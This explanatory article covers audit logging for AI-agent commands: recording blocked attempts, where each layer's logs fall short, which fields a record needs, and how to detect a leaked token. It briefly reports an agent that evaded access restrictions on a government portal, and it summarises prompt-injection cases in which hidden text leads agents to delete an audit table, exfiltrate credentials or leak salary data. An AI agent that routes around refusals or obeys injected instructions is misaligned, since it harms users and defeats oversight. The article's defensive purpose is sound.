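# Audit logs of commands issued by AI agents: recording blocked attempts and detecting misuse of a leaked credential

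## What is an audit log of AI-issued commands, and why record commands that never ran?

An audit log of AI-issued commands is a time-ordered record of what an AI agent tried to do and the result of each attempt, kept for later review and protected against change. An agent here is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. A command is any action the agent asks software to perform, such as running a line of text in the operating system's shell, changing a file or calling an online service. Every command counts as an attempt, whether or not it ran. An attempt is blocked if a rule, a classifier (a program that sorts commands into acceptable and unacceptable), a person or a service refused it before it took effect.

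Audit trails are much older than language models. *A Guide to Understanding Audit in Trusted Systems*, a US government manual from the late 1980s, describes their purpose as detecting and deterring break-ins and revealing misuse. That purpose is almost the same for agents, but the person whose name is on an agent's command may not have chosen it or even read it. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, has no service account of its own, so its shell commands and file edits are logged under the developer who started the session, according to Anthropic's monitoring documentation.

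### From a model's output to a command

A language model only produces text. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, "the model never runs anything on its own"; it emits a structured request, and other code runs the operation. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the exchange in five steps. The application sends the model a prompt and a list of tools. The model returns a tool call, which names a tool and supplies its arguments. The application executes code with those arguments, then sends the output back to the model, and the model replies with a final answer or more tool calls. Each call shares an identifier with its output, so a log can link each request to what happened. A single reply can contain several calls, each of which is a separate attempt.

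Software can check a command after the model requests it and before it runs. The enforcement point is the software that receives the request and decides whether the command may run. In Claude Code, this can be a hook, a program that the agent's software calls at a fixed moment, such as just before a shell command runs.

For example, a small company might use a coding agent to maintain a web shop on a remote server, with the agent's software running on a developer's laptop. When the model proposes restarting the shop, the software sends the proposal to an enforcement point on the laptop, which checks it against the company's rules and, if they don't settle whether it is allowed, asks the developer. If the rules or the developer allow the command, the software sends it over the internet to the server with a token, a secret string that lets whoever presents it act with its owner's permissions.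 The server checks the token, runs the command and returns the output with an exit code, a number that is zero when the command succeeded. The software passes the output to the model, which chooses the next action.

So a command can be refused at two points on this path, on the laptop and at the server. The check can also alter a command without refusing it. In Claude Code, the permission decision may rewrite a tool's input, and Anthropic warns that the parameters in the decision record may then differ from those in the result record. A log that began only at execution would contain the rewritten command but not the one the model first proposed.

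### Five outcomes

A log has to distinguish at least five outcomes, because a reviewer would draw a different conclusion from each. The table lists them with the events that Claude Code exports.

| Outcome | Did the command take effect? | What Claude Code exports |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed and completed | Yes | An "accept" decision, then a result marked as a success |
| Allowed and failed | Perhaps in part | An "accept" decision, then a result marked as a failure, with an error category |
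| Blocked by a rule | No | A "reject" decision with the source "config" or "hook", and no result |
| Refused by a person | No | A "reject" decision with the source "user_reject", or "user_abort" if the person dismissed the question, and no result |
| Timed out | Unknown | No separate value; the error category and the duration are the clues |

A command that fails can still do harm. A script that stops at its third step, for example, has already carried out the first two. A timeout is even less clear, because it means only that the software stopped waiting. The command may have finished on the server or may still be running there.

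These categories overlap in practice, which can mislead a reviewer. The source "config" covers deny rules, company policy and the session's permission mode, and the event does not record which of them applied. It also covers faults, such as when the program that should have asked for permission returns an invalid answer. Before version 2.1.216, Claude Code exported these faults as "user_reject", as though a person had refused. A deny rule in a developer's personal settings is still logged as "config" in an interactive session and as "user_reject" in an automated one, so a count of human refusals across both kinds of session will include some made by rules.

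shellfirm, a program that checks shell commands before they run, divides things up differently. shellfirm's *Audit Trail for Automation* lists four outcomes: allowed, denied, skipped and cancelled. Its documented fields stop at the decision and include no exit code, so a restart that worked and a restart that crashed leave the same "allowed". It does handle interruptions with some care when a person is at the keyboard. It writes a "cancelled" entry before it asks the person to confirm, and a second entry with the same identifier once the person has answered, so that if the person breaks off, the first entry survives. For an agent's commands, which involve no such question, it writes only the final entry. A crash in the middle of the check could therefore leave nothing at all.

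For the web shop, three entries might look like this, with one line per attempt:

```json
{"time":"2026-10-05T09:14:02Z","agent":"coder-1","call":"c-107","token_fp":"7d3e91","command":"systemctl restart shop","decision":"allowed","outcome":"completed","exit":0}
{"time":"2026-10-05T09:14:20Z","agent":"coder-1","call":"c-108","token_fp":"7d3e91","command":"cat /srv/shop/.env","decision":"blocked","by":"rule:no-secret-files","outcome":"not_run"}
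{"time":"2026-10-05T09:15:47Z","agent":"coder-1","call":"c-109","token_fp":"7d3e91","command":"npm test","decision":"allowed","outcome":"failed","exit":1}
```

The agent restarted the shop. It then tried to print a settings file, where developers often keep passwords, but a rule on the laptop blocked the command. Last, it ran the shop's tests, and they failed, which usually means only that the code has a bug. The blocked entry has no exit code because the command never ran. The field `token_fp` holds a token fingerprint, a hash or public identifier that identifies the token without revealing it. A working log would need more fields.

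### How an audit log differs from a debugging trace

Developers already collect detailed records of their agents for debugging, which is a different purpose from auditing. A debugging trace follows one request through the software and records each step and how long it took, so that a developer can find out why the request was slow or where it failed. Anthropic's Claude Code separates log events from traces. Log events are structured records of prompts, requests and tool results, while traces consist of spans, which are timed stretches of work nested inside one another.

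Refusals do appear in the trace. One span covers the wait for a permission decision and carries the value "accept" or "reject". But that span always ends with its error status unset, so a developer who reads the trace in the usual way, by filtering for errors, will miss the refusal. This is sensible for debugging, because the software worked as designed, but it hides the entry an auditor most needs to see.

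An audit log also has to last longer than a trace, which is needed only until the bug is fixed. Months later, the log may have to convince somebody who has reason to doubt the agent, the developer or the machine the agent ran on. Claude Code saves a transcript of each session, but these transcripts make a poor audit log because a cleanup routine deletes old ones, by default after 30 days, and the format changes between versions.

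Exported events come closer, but Anthropic leaves the text of commands out of them unless an administrator turns it on. With the setting off, a rejected shell command leaves an entry showing that it was refused and where the refusal came from, but not what the agent tried to run. There are privacy reasons for this default, though it means a company can wrongly believe that it is recording the commands it blocks.

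*A Model of Security Monitoring* (Bishop, 1989) distinguishes logging, the recording of information, from auditing, the analysis of it. The distinction still applies in current products. Claude Code emits the raw events, and Anthropic leaves detecting anomalies to whatever system the customer sends them to.

### Where the idea comes from

The use of audit trails to find misuse goes back to James P. Anderson Co.'s *Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance* (1980), a study for a customer with several large shared computers. The customer already had audit data from the machines' accounting records, and most of it went to data-processing staff for review rather than to the people who owned the information. The report proposed that security officers use the same data to work out what was normal for each user and then look for departures from it.

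Early on, the report argued that records of failed logons would give security officers "a substantial warning of unauthorized activity" and identify at least the location it came from. Most systems did not collect these records, because doing so on a large machine with many users would have taken up too many resources. The report suggested an immediate alert when failures from one connection passed a threshold. (shellfirm's documentation has a similar sample alert for agents, for any session with more than five denials.) It also warned that a log of failed logons might fill up with the passwords of honest users who had mistyped something.

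The report's most relevant category here is the masquerader, someone who uses another person's identifier and password. Such a person "is a legitimate user as far as the computer system is concerned", and no single feature reveals the masquerade. But according to the report, a masquerader's activity adds to the real user's, so it might show up as use at odd hours, unusual frequency or volume, or an unfamiliar pattern of files and programs.

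Dorothy Denning's *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987) turned this approach into a design that did not depend on any particular machine. Her audit record has six parts: who acted, what the action was, what it acted on, which exception the system raised (if any), what resources it used and when. In her example, a user named Smith tries to copy a program into a system library where he has no permission to write. The system produces one record for running the copy command, one for reading the file and one for the failed write, with the violation noted in the exception field. Denning's model then compares such records with statistical profiles of normal behaviour.

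### Two reasons to keep the refusals

A simpler reason to record commands that never ran is that a log of successes leaves out what the agent tried. Without its middle line, the web shop's log would show only that an agent restarted a service and ran some tests. The attempt to open a settings file may have an innocent explanation, since an agent looking for a faulty setting could well do that, but a reviewer can't investigate an attempt that the log omits.

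The order of events also matters, because an agent that is refused may try another way. An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine in autumn 2026 described an OpenAI agent that was researching spending on medicines when it got around access restrictions on an Australian government portal and reached non-public files. The piece argued that an agent should not quietly treat a blocked request as an instruction to find another route. To notice this, a reviewer needs to see the refusal and the later success in sequence, because the success alone can look like ordinary work.

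The other reason concerns the bearer token that the web shop's server accepts, a type of token that Jones and Hardt (2012) defined for the web in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*. Anyone who has such a token can use it in any way that any other holder can, without proving possession of a cryptographic key. The client puts the token in a header of each request, and the server serves the request if the token is valid.

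Now suppose that the developer copies the token into a configuration file and publishes the file in a public code repository. A stranger finds the token and uses it to send the server a command. The token has the same fingerprint and permissions whoever uses it, so the server cannot tell from the token whether the stranger or the agent sent the request. The stranger is what James P. Anderson Co. called a masquerader, but uses a token instead of a password. The stranger's request also bypasses the laptop, so the rule that kept the agent away from the settings file does not apply. Unless the server has its own rule, it will run the command that the laptop blocked.

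The stranger doesn't know what the token permits. Suppose it allows restarts and tests but not changes to user accounts, and the stranger asks for a list of the accounts. Under the standard, the server should answer with status code 403 and the error "insufficient_scope", meaning the request needs higher privileges than the token provides. If the company has meanwhile revoked the token, the answer should be 401 and "invalid_token". The agent has never asked for user accounts, so the 403 in the server's log may be the first sign that somebody else has the token.

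A refused command is only a possible sign that a token has leaked. An agent that mistakenly attempts a command outside its permissions will get the same 403, and a token that expires in the middle of a job will produce the same 401. A stranger who stays within the token's permissions will cause no refusals, so the server's log will contain only successful commands, some of which the agent never sent.

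## Where can a command be recorded, and what does each place miss?

A command can leave a record in five places between the model and the command's effect: the agent's own software, a gateway in front of its tools, the operating system, the edge of the agent's network, and the service that carries out the command. Different people often control these places. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that the user who asked for the task, the model that chose the action, the software that holds the token, and the service that receives the request may all be separate parties.

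Suppose the web shop's agent runs `deploy.sh`, a script on the developer's laptop that builds the site and then uses the token to send the server a restart request. Each place where this command can be recorded would capture something different. Records made on the laptop or at a gateway form the agent-side log, and the server's records form the service-side log.

### Hooks in the agent's software

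A hook receives the command as the model proposed it, before it runs. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, starts a hook just before a shell command, passes it a description of the command and waits for it to return "allow", "deny" or "ask". For `deploy.sh`, a hook would record the single line the agent issued. It would miss the programs the script starts and the request it sends to the server, because the agent didn't issue those as separate commands.

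Elastic's *13 million tool calls*, from August 2026, describes logging by hook in unusual detail. Elastic, which sells search and security software, had given hundreds of developers an agent that could run shell commands and edit files on their laptops, then realised it had no record of what the agent did. It wrote a script of about 280 lines, which Cursor's hooks call for thirteen kinds of event. For each event, the script adds an entry to a file on the laptop, and a separate program sends the entries to a central database. Each entry gives the user, the machine, the session and the command or file path, but omits prompts, file contents and the model's replies for privacy reasons.

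Elastic tested the script on one laptop for about six weeks, then installed it across the company in May. Within a week it was collecting hundreds of thousands of events, and in two months it logged over 13 million from more than 1,100 machines and nearly 900 users. The number of commands is smaller because one shell command can produce one event before it runs and another after.

Elastic's log showed about four file reads for every shell command, which the company had not expected. A log of shell commands alone would have missed most of what the agents did. Elastic's log also revealed more than 300 MCP servers, programs that offer tools to agents through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol. Of these servers, 86% had only one or two users each. Until then, Elastic's list of MCP servers had depended on what people remembered to mention.

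Elastic's script returns "allow" whenever Cursor waits for a response, so it records attempts but never blocks them. An "allow" from a hook does not override Cursor's separate approval process for MCP tools, according to a support reply in the Cursor forum thread *The cursor hooks did not execute as expected*. A developer could therefore reject a call that Elastic's script had allowed, and the script's "before" entry would show only that the agent had requested it.

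The same reply acknowledged a bug that made Cursor, in the mode that runs everything, ignore the answer "ask" and run the shell command without asking anybody. Cursor may have fixed this since, but a record of a hook's answer is still weaker evidence than a record of what the agent's software then did.

Some of the gaps in Elastic's logs came from ordinary faults. Cursor split the script's path at spaces, so a script whose path contained a space silently failed to run. Elastic also found that Cursor read its hook settings only at startup, so machines reported a successful installation but logged nothing until someone restarted the editor. (According to Cursor's documentation, the settings reload automatically, so this may depend on the version.) A developer with administrator rights can also remove the hooks. On Linux, Elastic distributes the hooks through its company Cursor account, so they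 don't reach anyone who logs in with a personal account.

### Commands that started and never finished

A "before" event and an "after" event for the same command make a pair, and a "before" event without a partner points to a command that may not have finished. In the web shop's log, such a command might look like this:

```json
{"time":"2026-10-05T09:20:11Z","call":"c-110","event":"before","command":"npm run migrate"}
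{"time":"2026-10-05T09:20:40Z","call":"c-111","event":"before","command":"git status"}
{"time":"2026-10-05T09:20:41Z","call":"c-111","event":"after","exit":0}
```

The agent started a change to the shop's database as call c-110, but no "after" event followed. If there is still none an hour later, the developer should check whether the database is partly changed. A log with only "after" events would show only the harmless `git status`.

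Pairing works best when each call has its own identifier. Claude Code passes one to the hook that runs before a command. The main fields in Elastic's log identify the session but not the call, so a reviewer with only those fields would have to match commands by text and time. This is unreliable when an agent runs the same test ten times in a row.

A record from before a command with no matching record from after it doesn't prove that the command hung. The laptop may have crashed, the logging script may have failed, or someone may have refused the command after the first hook ran. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* lists an event for calls that Claude Code's automatic mode denies, but none for calls that a person refuses. A log built only from these hooks would show a person's refusal as an unfinished command. Hooks also run in parallel, so a logging hook can record a proposed command without recording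 that another hook blocked it.

A log can also make finished commands look unfinished. Claude can start shell commands through a tool called Monitor. In recent versions, a hook that an administrator has set up for ordinary shell commands runs before Monitor commands but not after them, so a log that relies on this hook would not record that any of them ended.

### Writing the entry first, and what to do if that fails

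A command needs to be logged before it starts, because some commands make later logging impossible. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes an agent asked to summarise customer feedback. An instruction hidden in the feedback leads the model to issue a database query that also deletes a table called `audit_log`. If the company kept its log in that table, the query would delete even an entry written beforehand, so the entry should also be stored somewhere the command can't reach.

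Current products are less strict than this. Elastic's script sends its "allow" before writing to disk, so that a full disk can't delay the agent. The command may then start before its entry exists. Claude Code sends its log events in batches, every five seconds by default according to Anthropic's *Monitoring*, so a crash could lose the last few events.

A company also has to decide what happens when the logging breaks. A system that fails open lets the command run without an entry, while one that fails closed stops the command. Both Cursor and Claude Code generally fail open. In Cursor, a hook blocks a command by ending with exit code 2, and after any other error code the command goes ahead. Claude Code treats most failures the same way, including a script that crashes, takes too long or doesn't exist. Anthropic warns that exit code 1, the usual sign of failure on Unix, does not block the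 command.

This matters most when one hook both enforces a rule and records the result. If an administrator misspells the path to that hook, the rule isn't enforced and nothing is recorded. Claude Code shows an error in the session, but somebody has to notice it. Since version 2.1.295, an administrator can make a hook fail closed by setting `onFailure` to "block", though this has no effect on hooks that run in the background. Cursor has a similar setting called `failClosed`.

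Elastic chose to fail open, letting commands run even when the logging script fails, because it expected developers to uninstall anything that slowed them down. The worst result of a bug in the script is then a missing log entry. But anyone who can break the script can act without being recorded, and an agent could break it by accident if it filled the disk. Failing closed removes that gap but stops all work whenever the log has a fault.

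A company can choose differently for each tool, because Claude Code's hooks can apply to particular tools. The web shop could fail closed for shell commands, which may use the token, and fail open for file reads. If its agent, like Elastic's, makes four reads for every shell command, much of its work would continue during a logging fault. For a company that relies on the log to investigate misuse, this seems better than failing open for every tool.

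### A gateway in front of the tools

A gateway is a server that tool calls pass through on their way to the tools. It can collect records from many laptops in one place, where a developer who controls only one laptop can't edit them. The gateway log in SecureAuth's *Agent Trail* covers calls that ran, calls that a rule blocked, calls over a usage limit, and requests for approval that someone granted, declined or left to expire. The entry for a blocked call usually includes the rule that blocked it. If no rule matched, the gateway blocks the call by default and the entry doesn't include a rule.

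SecureAuth labels both blocked calls and crashed calls "Tool Failed", so a count of that label includes crashes as well as blocked attempts. A reviewer has to open an entry to find out whether the call was blocked or crashed.

A gateway records only what passes through it. `deploy.sh` runs in the laptop's own shell and sends its request straight to the server, so SecureAuth's log would contain neither the script nor the request. The log would also miss any call that a hook on the laptop blocks before it reaches the gateway.

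The program that provides the tools can also keep the log, as the security company Zscaler's MCP server does. According to Zscaler's *Tool-Call Audit Logging*, the server writes one line for each call, with its arguments, and a second for the result or error. A call line with no second line would show that the call didn't finish, much as a missing "after" event does.

AEGIS, the research system by Yuan and colleagues, combines a gateway with code that attaches itself to the libraries the agent's software uses to communicate with a language model. When the model requests a tool call, this code sends the tool's name and arguments to the gateway and holds the call until the gateway responds. The gateway extracts all the text from the arguments, down to 32 levels of nesting, and checks it against 22 patterns for threats such as database attacks and access to sensitive files. It then applies the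 company's rules and either allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to decide within five minutes. It records each decision, including the arguments of the calls it blocks.

In a test of 1,000 consecutive calls on a local installation, AEGIS added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. (The labels on the paper's plot differ slightly and put the median at 8.1.) A model typically takes between one and thirty seconds to reply, so a user would not notice the delay. Yuan and colleagues don't list writing the log entry among the steps they timed, and a remote gateway would be slower. Even so, the result suggests that speed is not a good reason to wait until after calls run to check them.

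AEGIS blocked all 48 attacks in the test, but this result deserves more caution because the researchers chose the attacks from documented techniques, which its patterns also look for. They acknowledge that it may miss new variants. Even if the 48 had been a random sample of real attacks, a perfect score would be compatible with a true miss rate of about 6%.

AEGIS also wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls, or 1.2%, and all six were ordinary database queries that contained an "or" condition. At that rate, a million calls would produce about 12,000 false alarms, each logged as a suspicious attempt. The real figure would depend heavily on how many of the calls were database queries.

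### The operating system

The operating system can record each program that starts and which program started it. For `deploy.sh`, this record would include the shell, the build tools and the program that contacted the server, all of which the hook missed. But Elastic argues that security software on a laptop can't tell the agent from the developer, because the agent works under the developer's account and inside programs the developer launched.

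In an article about an alert on a Mac, Elastic traced a series of shells back to Claude Code through the chain of parent programs. The shells had logged in to a temporary internet address, collected data from an application, opened a tunnel to the internet and installed a program that would start by itself. This activity was still hard to judge, because coding agents routinely open shells and install helper programs, and the company trusted the parent program. Without the prompt or the model's request, an analyst could see which program had started the commands but not why.

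The operating system has almost no record of the agent's blocked attempts. When the rule on the laptop stopped the web shop's agent from printing the settings file, no program started, so there was nothing to record. The operating system can log only the attempts that it blocks itself, such as an attempt to write to a protected folder. It may also miss calls that the agent's software makes directly to online services, because these don't start a new program and appear only as network traffic from one that is already running.

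### The sandbox's network boundary

Some companies run agents in a sandbox, an environment that limits what the programs inside it can reach. All traffic to the outside must cross the sandbox's boundary, so the boundary is a natural place for a log. NVIDIA's sandbox software NemoClaw records every decision about an outgoing connection, according to the company's *How do I get a real-time audit log of every network request* (2026). Each record gives the destination, the port, the program that tried to connect, and whether the sandbox allowed the connection, denied it, or let it through after an operator approved it.

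These refusals are useful because they include connections that the agent never explicitly requested. If `deploy.sh` tried to send data to an unknown address, the hook would record only the script's name, while the boundary would record the address and the denial.

However, the sandbox boundary records where a connection goes, but not the command it carries. Requests to restart the shop and to list its user accounts would produce the same entry, since both go from the same program to the same server. A command that stays inside the sandbox, such as deleting a folder, produces no entry.

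The boundary can also stop another log from being delivered. Anthropic's agent Cowork runs in a virtual machine and sends its log events from there to a collector, the server that receives them. Anthropic's documentation warns that if an administrator restricts outgoing traffic and forgets to allow the collector's address, the events disappear without an error.

### What products record by default

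Many of these records don't exist until somebody turns them on. The table compares the defaults that the companies describe in their own documentation.

| Product | What a company must do to get a log | Are refusals in it? | What the default leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Turn on telemetry and choose where to send it | Yes, by rules and by people | The text of commands |
| Cowork | Enter the address of a collector | Yes, by people | Prompts and details of tool calls |
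| SecureAuth's gateway | Send calls through the gateway | Yes, usually with the rule | Anything older than three months |
| Zscaler's MCP server | Turn on tool-call logging | Only as errors from the tool | Response data, and arguments whose names suggest a secret |
| NVIDIA's NemoClaw | Run the agent in the sandbox | Yes, for connections | A copy outside the local machine |

Elastic Security Labs notes that Claude Code and Cowork both send the permission decision and the tool's result as separate events. A company can therefore look for decisions without results and doesn't need to write a hook. Cowork distinguishes actions the user approved, actions the user rejected and actions that started automatically under existing permissions, according to Anthropic's *Monitor Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*. In Claude Code, a developer can turn off the export of log events unless the administrator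 locks that setting.

OpenAI's coding agent Codex keeps similar records. *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability* (Vaughan, 2026), an independent guide, describes an event that records whether a tool call was approved, denied or aborted, and whether the decision came from the configuration or the user. Codex records the text of prompts only if someone turns that setting on.

The defaults suit companies that want to measure usage without collecting their developers' work, but they are poorly suited to investigations. A company that installs Claude Code or Zscaler's server and keeps the defaults will not have a log when it first needs one.

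### The service that receives the call

The web shop's server is the last place on the path, and the only one that handles every request made with the token. For `deploy.sh`, it would record a request for a restart, the token's fingerprint and the address the request came from. It would not record the build or anything else that happened only on the laptop, including the attempt to print the settings file, which the laptop blocked. The refusals in the service-side log are the server's own, such as a 403 for a request that the token doesn't permit.

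The other four places record only what happens on the agent's side. When the stranger from the public repository uses the token from another computer, no hook runs, the laptop's operating system starts no program and nothing crosses the sandbox's boundary. The request also bypasses the gateway, unless the company has set the server to accept only requests that come through the gateway. Yuan and colleagues describe the same limitation in AEGIS, which does not protect against calls from outside the software it monitors.

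Even if the agent-side log on the laptop held every command the agent had attempted, it would contain nothing about the stranger. The stranger's commands would be in the service-side log. The company could identify them because they had no matching entries in the agent-side log, but only if it had kept both logs.

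## What should each record contain, and what do laws and standards require?

A company can match entries in an agent-side log to those in a service-side log only if both have fields it can compare. The web shop's short entry for the blocked settings file has eight fields, which are enough to show that a rule on the laptop stopped the agent. They don't show who gave the agent its task, which version of the rule applied or which computer the command came from, all of which someone investigating a leaked token months later would want to know.

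### A complete record of one blocked command

A fuller record of the same attempt could look like this:

```json
{
  "time": "2026-10-05T09:14:20.318Z",
  "session": "s-2291",
  "call": "c-108",
  "previous_call": "c-107",
  "agent": "coder-1",
  "responsible_human": "dana@shop.example",
  "token_fp": "7d3e91",
  "source_address": "203.0.113.24",
  "command": "cat /srv/shop/.env",
  "decision": "blocked",
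  "rule": "no-secret-files",
  "policy_version": "14",
  "approver": null,
  "outcome": "not_run"
}
```

| Field | What a reviewer can find out from it later |
|---|---|
| `time` | Whether the attempt came before or after another event, such as the publication of the token |
| `session` | What else the agent did during the same piece of work |
| `call` | Which result, if any, belongs to this attempt |
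| `previous_call` | What the agent tried just before, and whether an entry is missing |
| `agent` | Which agent acted, if several use the same token |
| `responsible_human` | Whom to ask about the work |
| `token_fp` | Which entries in the server's log involve the same token |
| `source_address` | Whether the command came from the usual computer or network |
| `command` | Exactly what the agent tried to do, including the arguments |
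| `decision` | Whether the enforcement point let the command through |
| `rule` and `policy_version` | Why it refused, and whether it would still refuse today |
| `approver` | Whether a person made the decision, and who |
| `outcome` | Whether anything on the server could have changed |

The recorded times are useful only if the laptop's and server's clocks agree. If the laptop's clock is two minutes slow, a reviewer may fail to match a restart in the server's log with the command that caused it and suspect an intruder.

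The source address can be misleading in a similar way. A laptop often has access only to its private address on the office network, while the server receives the public address of the office router. The record should contain the public address, because the server logs that one. A gateway receives the caller's address directly. SecureAuth's *Audit log* describes entries for tool calls that include the address and the user agent, a short text the calling program sends to identify itself.

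Each record has to contain the exact command, except for any passwords the company removes. An entry that read "tried to open a settings file" could refer to either `.env` or `.env.example`, which is usually a template with no real passwords. If a hook rewrites commands, the record needs both the original and the rewritten command.

The version of the rules matters because companies change them. If the web shop drops `no-secret-files` in November, a reviewer who looks for the rule in December won't find it and may mistake the October refusal for a fault. SecureAuth's gateway avoids this by storing the policy's identifier, name and description with each call it blocks, so a reviewer can identify the policy even after someone has renamed or changed it. The gateway also logs each change to a policy.

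In the `approver` field, `null` means the software asked nobody for approval. Omitting the field would save space, but a reviewer could then confuse a decision made by a rule with a logging fault. If the software had asked, the approver might have been someone other than Dana, the developer who started the session.

The format documented by shellfirm has many of these fields, including the exact command, the session and the rules that matched. It has no fields for the responsible human, the token, the source address or the version of the rules. It also has a field that the web shop lacks, which estimates how much a command could affect, from a single resource to the whole machine.

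shellfirm's sample log also shows why a link to the preceding attempt is useful. An agent tries to overwrite the history of a project's main branch, and the program denies it. Five seconds later, the same session issues a milder form of the command, which first checks for other people's new work, and the program allows it. A reviewer can connect the two entries by their session and time. That becomes difficult when an agent issues many commands at once, and a `previous_call` field would show the order directly.

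### A valid token with no request behind it

The field for the responsible human is the hardest to fill in correctly, because the person named on the laptop's account may not have asked for the command.

Surapani and colleagues call this problem the attribution gap. A call carries a valid credential, but nobody can trace it to a task a human authorised. They consider such a call more dangerous than one without a credential, because it passes every formal check and looks legitimate.

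The gap can occur even when nobody does anything wrong. Suppose Dana asks an agent why orders are arriving slowly. The agent hands part of the work to a second agent with the instruction "check the server". The second agent decides that a restart would help and sends a restart command with the company's token. The server accepts the token and restarts the shop.

A week later, a customer complains about an order that disappeared during the restart. The server's log contains the token's fingerprint, and the second agent's log contains the words "check the server", but neither contains Dana's question. Although both agents used valid credentials, the company can't show whether anyone asked for a restart.

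In an ordinary web application, a change is easy to trace to a person because it belongs to a session, and the session belongs to whoever logged in. With several agents, the company has to combine logs that may have different formats and belong to different organisations, and it can't trace the change if one log is missing. The agents between the person and the change may also shorten the original request or drop it.

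Surapani and colleagues found the gap in the documented designs of two common arrangements. When an agent reaches its tools through the Model Context Protocol with OAuth tokens, the agent's software and the tool server identify themselves to each other, but the token doesn't identify the person behind the request. Amazon's Bedrock Agents service runs each agent under a role in the customer's cloud account, and every call can be traced to that role but not to a person. The researchers analyzed only specifications and documentation, so their study doesn't show how often companies have filled the gap with their own software.

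The web shop could narrow the gap by adding a field that identifies the instruction that started the work. Each agent would pass the identifier unchanged to the agents it calls and send it to the server with every command. A reviewer could then trace the record of the restart back to Dana's question about slow orders and see that she hadn't asked for a restart.

Some proposed systems also have each agent add a cryptographic signature to a chain that begins with the person. A signature can prove that the holder of a particular key authorised a step, but not that Dana understood and intended the result, because the model chose the steps between her question and the restart. Surapani and colleagues regard this as an open problem that more cryptography will not solve. As one remedy, they suggest asking a person before consequential actions. If Dana had approved the restart itself, her name in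 the `approver` field would be much better evidence of her intent than her name in `responsible_human`.

### How many organisations can trace an agent's actions

In *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, 28% of respondents said they could reliably trace agents' actions "to a human or system" in all of their environments. Another 46% said they could do so in some environments, 9% could not do so at all, and 16% were unsure.

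The survey collected 285 responses online from IT and security professionals in September and October 2025, according to the announcement by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026). Even with a random sample of that size, the 28% would be uncertain by about five percentage points either way. The result also calls for some caution because Strata Identity, which sells software for managing the identities of people and agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

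Strata Identity (2026) and Surapani and colleagues also restate the figure as the share that can trace actions to a "human sponsor". But under the wording that the Cloud Security Alliance reports, a respondent who could trace an action only to a scheduled job, with no person attached, could have answered yes. The share that can always trace an action to a person may therefore be lower than 28%.

In the survey's full breakdown, 74% of respondents could trace actions in at least some of their environments, and only 9% said they couldn't do it anywhere. These results are better evidence of patchy records than of missing ones. They don't support the suggestion by Surapani and colleagues that, if the survey is representative, accountability is absent in about three-quarters of deployments.

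Some respondents had the tools without full coverage. In the same survey, 45% had end-to-end tracing of sessions and 43% had audit logging that captures context, but only 28% could trace actions everywhere. The web page for the full report, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Securing Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), adds that only 40% of organisations had agents in production, so some answers may describe pilots or plans.

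The Cloud Security Alliance reported on another survey, about what happens when an agent exceeds its scope. In it, 38% of respondents said they require human approval and 24% said they require a log entry. Some of the 38% may also keep a log if respondents could choose only one answer, but the results suggest that many companies don't think of logging as the automatic response.

### A calendar invitation and two refusals

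A record can lead back to the right request and still leave out why the agent issued a command. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer who asks an agent to summarise the issues users have reported in a software project. One of the reports contains hidden instructions to read the developer's cloud credentials, send them to an outside address and delete the project's history. The agent has the developer's permissions, so it can do all of this with ordinary commands. The log contains only "seemingly legitimate tool invocations", each of which would carry the developer's name.

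Surapani and colleagues trace a similar invented case, in which the enforcement point refuses one request, from the first request to the final record. A user asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings. The software gives the agent permission to read only that week's calendar. The enforcement point allows the agent's request for the list of meetings.

One of the invitations contains a request to send the user's salary information to an external email address. The software labels the invitations' text as untrusted when it reaches the model. The agent then proposes to look up the user's salary in the personnel system. The enforcement point blocks the lookup because the task doesn't cover that system and the proposal derives from untrusted text. The agent next proposes to email the external address, and the enforcement point blocks this too, because the user never gave the agent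 permission to send anything.

Neither refusal depends on recognising the sentence in the invitation as an attack, so both would still have happened if a filter for suspicious wording had missed it.

The enforcement point then records the arguments with sensitive parts removed, the matching rule, the untrusted sources that influenced the proposal, and the outcome. The record belongs to the user's session, and a hash links it to earlier records. The user receives a readable account of the refused email and can confirm the refusal, allow the action once, or narrow the agent's permissions.

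A reviewer needs the records of both refusals. The refused email alone shows only that an agent tried to write to somebody outside the company. The refused lookup shows what the email was probably for, and that the agent had not gotten the salary from the personnel system.

The web shop's record has no field for untrusted sources. With this field and the identifier for Dana's request, the entry for the settings file would gain two lines:

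```json
{
  "request": "r-58",
  "influenced_by": ["request:r-58", "file:README.md"]
}
```

A reviewer could now open `README.md` and check whether it told the agent to print the settings file. If it did, the reviewer would next try to find out who had changed `README.md`, which is a more useful lead than Dana's name.

In the new field, the software can list the texts a model was given to read, but it can't identify the sentence that led to a command, because the model's output can depend on all of them. In a long session, the list would become too long to be much help. Surapani and colleagues describe links of this kind as the part of a log that takes the most resources to record and search. They suggest keeping full links for high-risk actions and summaries for the rest.

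What the record can contain also depends on where the refusal happens. A check at the email service would receive a valid token and an external recipient but no information about the invitation, so it would have to refuse all external email or let this message through. Only software that follows the whole task can record the full reason for the refusal. But if a call bypasses that software, only a check at the email service can stop it and record the attempt.

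Surapani and colleagues explicitly say that blocked attempts belong in the log. In one test they propose for future systems, an assistant reads ten emails, one of which contains an instruction to forward a thread to an attacker. To pass, the system must refuse to forward the thread and record the attempt, blocked or not.

### What existing security standards ask for

Security standards written for people and ordinary software already cover the basic fields. Control AU-3 in SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets out what an audit record should contain. US federal agencies have to follow the catalogue, and other organisations can choose to. Requirement 10 of PCI DSS, the payment-card industry's security standard, covers logging. Businesses that accept cards generally agree to PCI DSS by contract, so it may well bind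 the web shop even though it isn't a law.

| Fields in the web shop's record | AU-3 | PCI DSS requirement 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Yes | Yes |
| Agent and responsible human | The identity of any people or programs involved | User identification |
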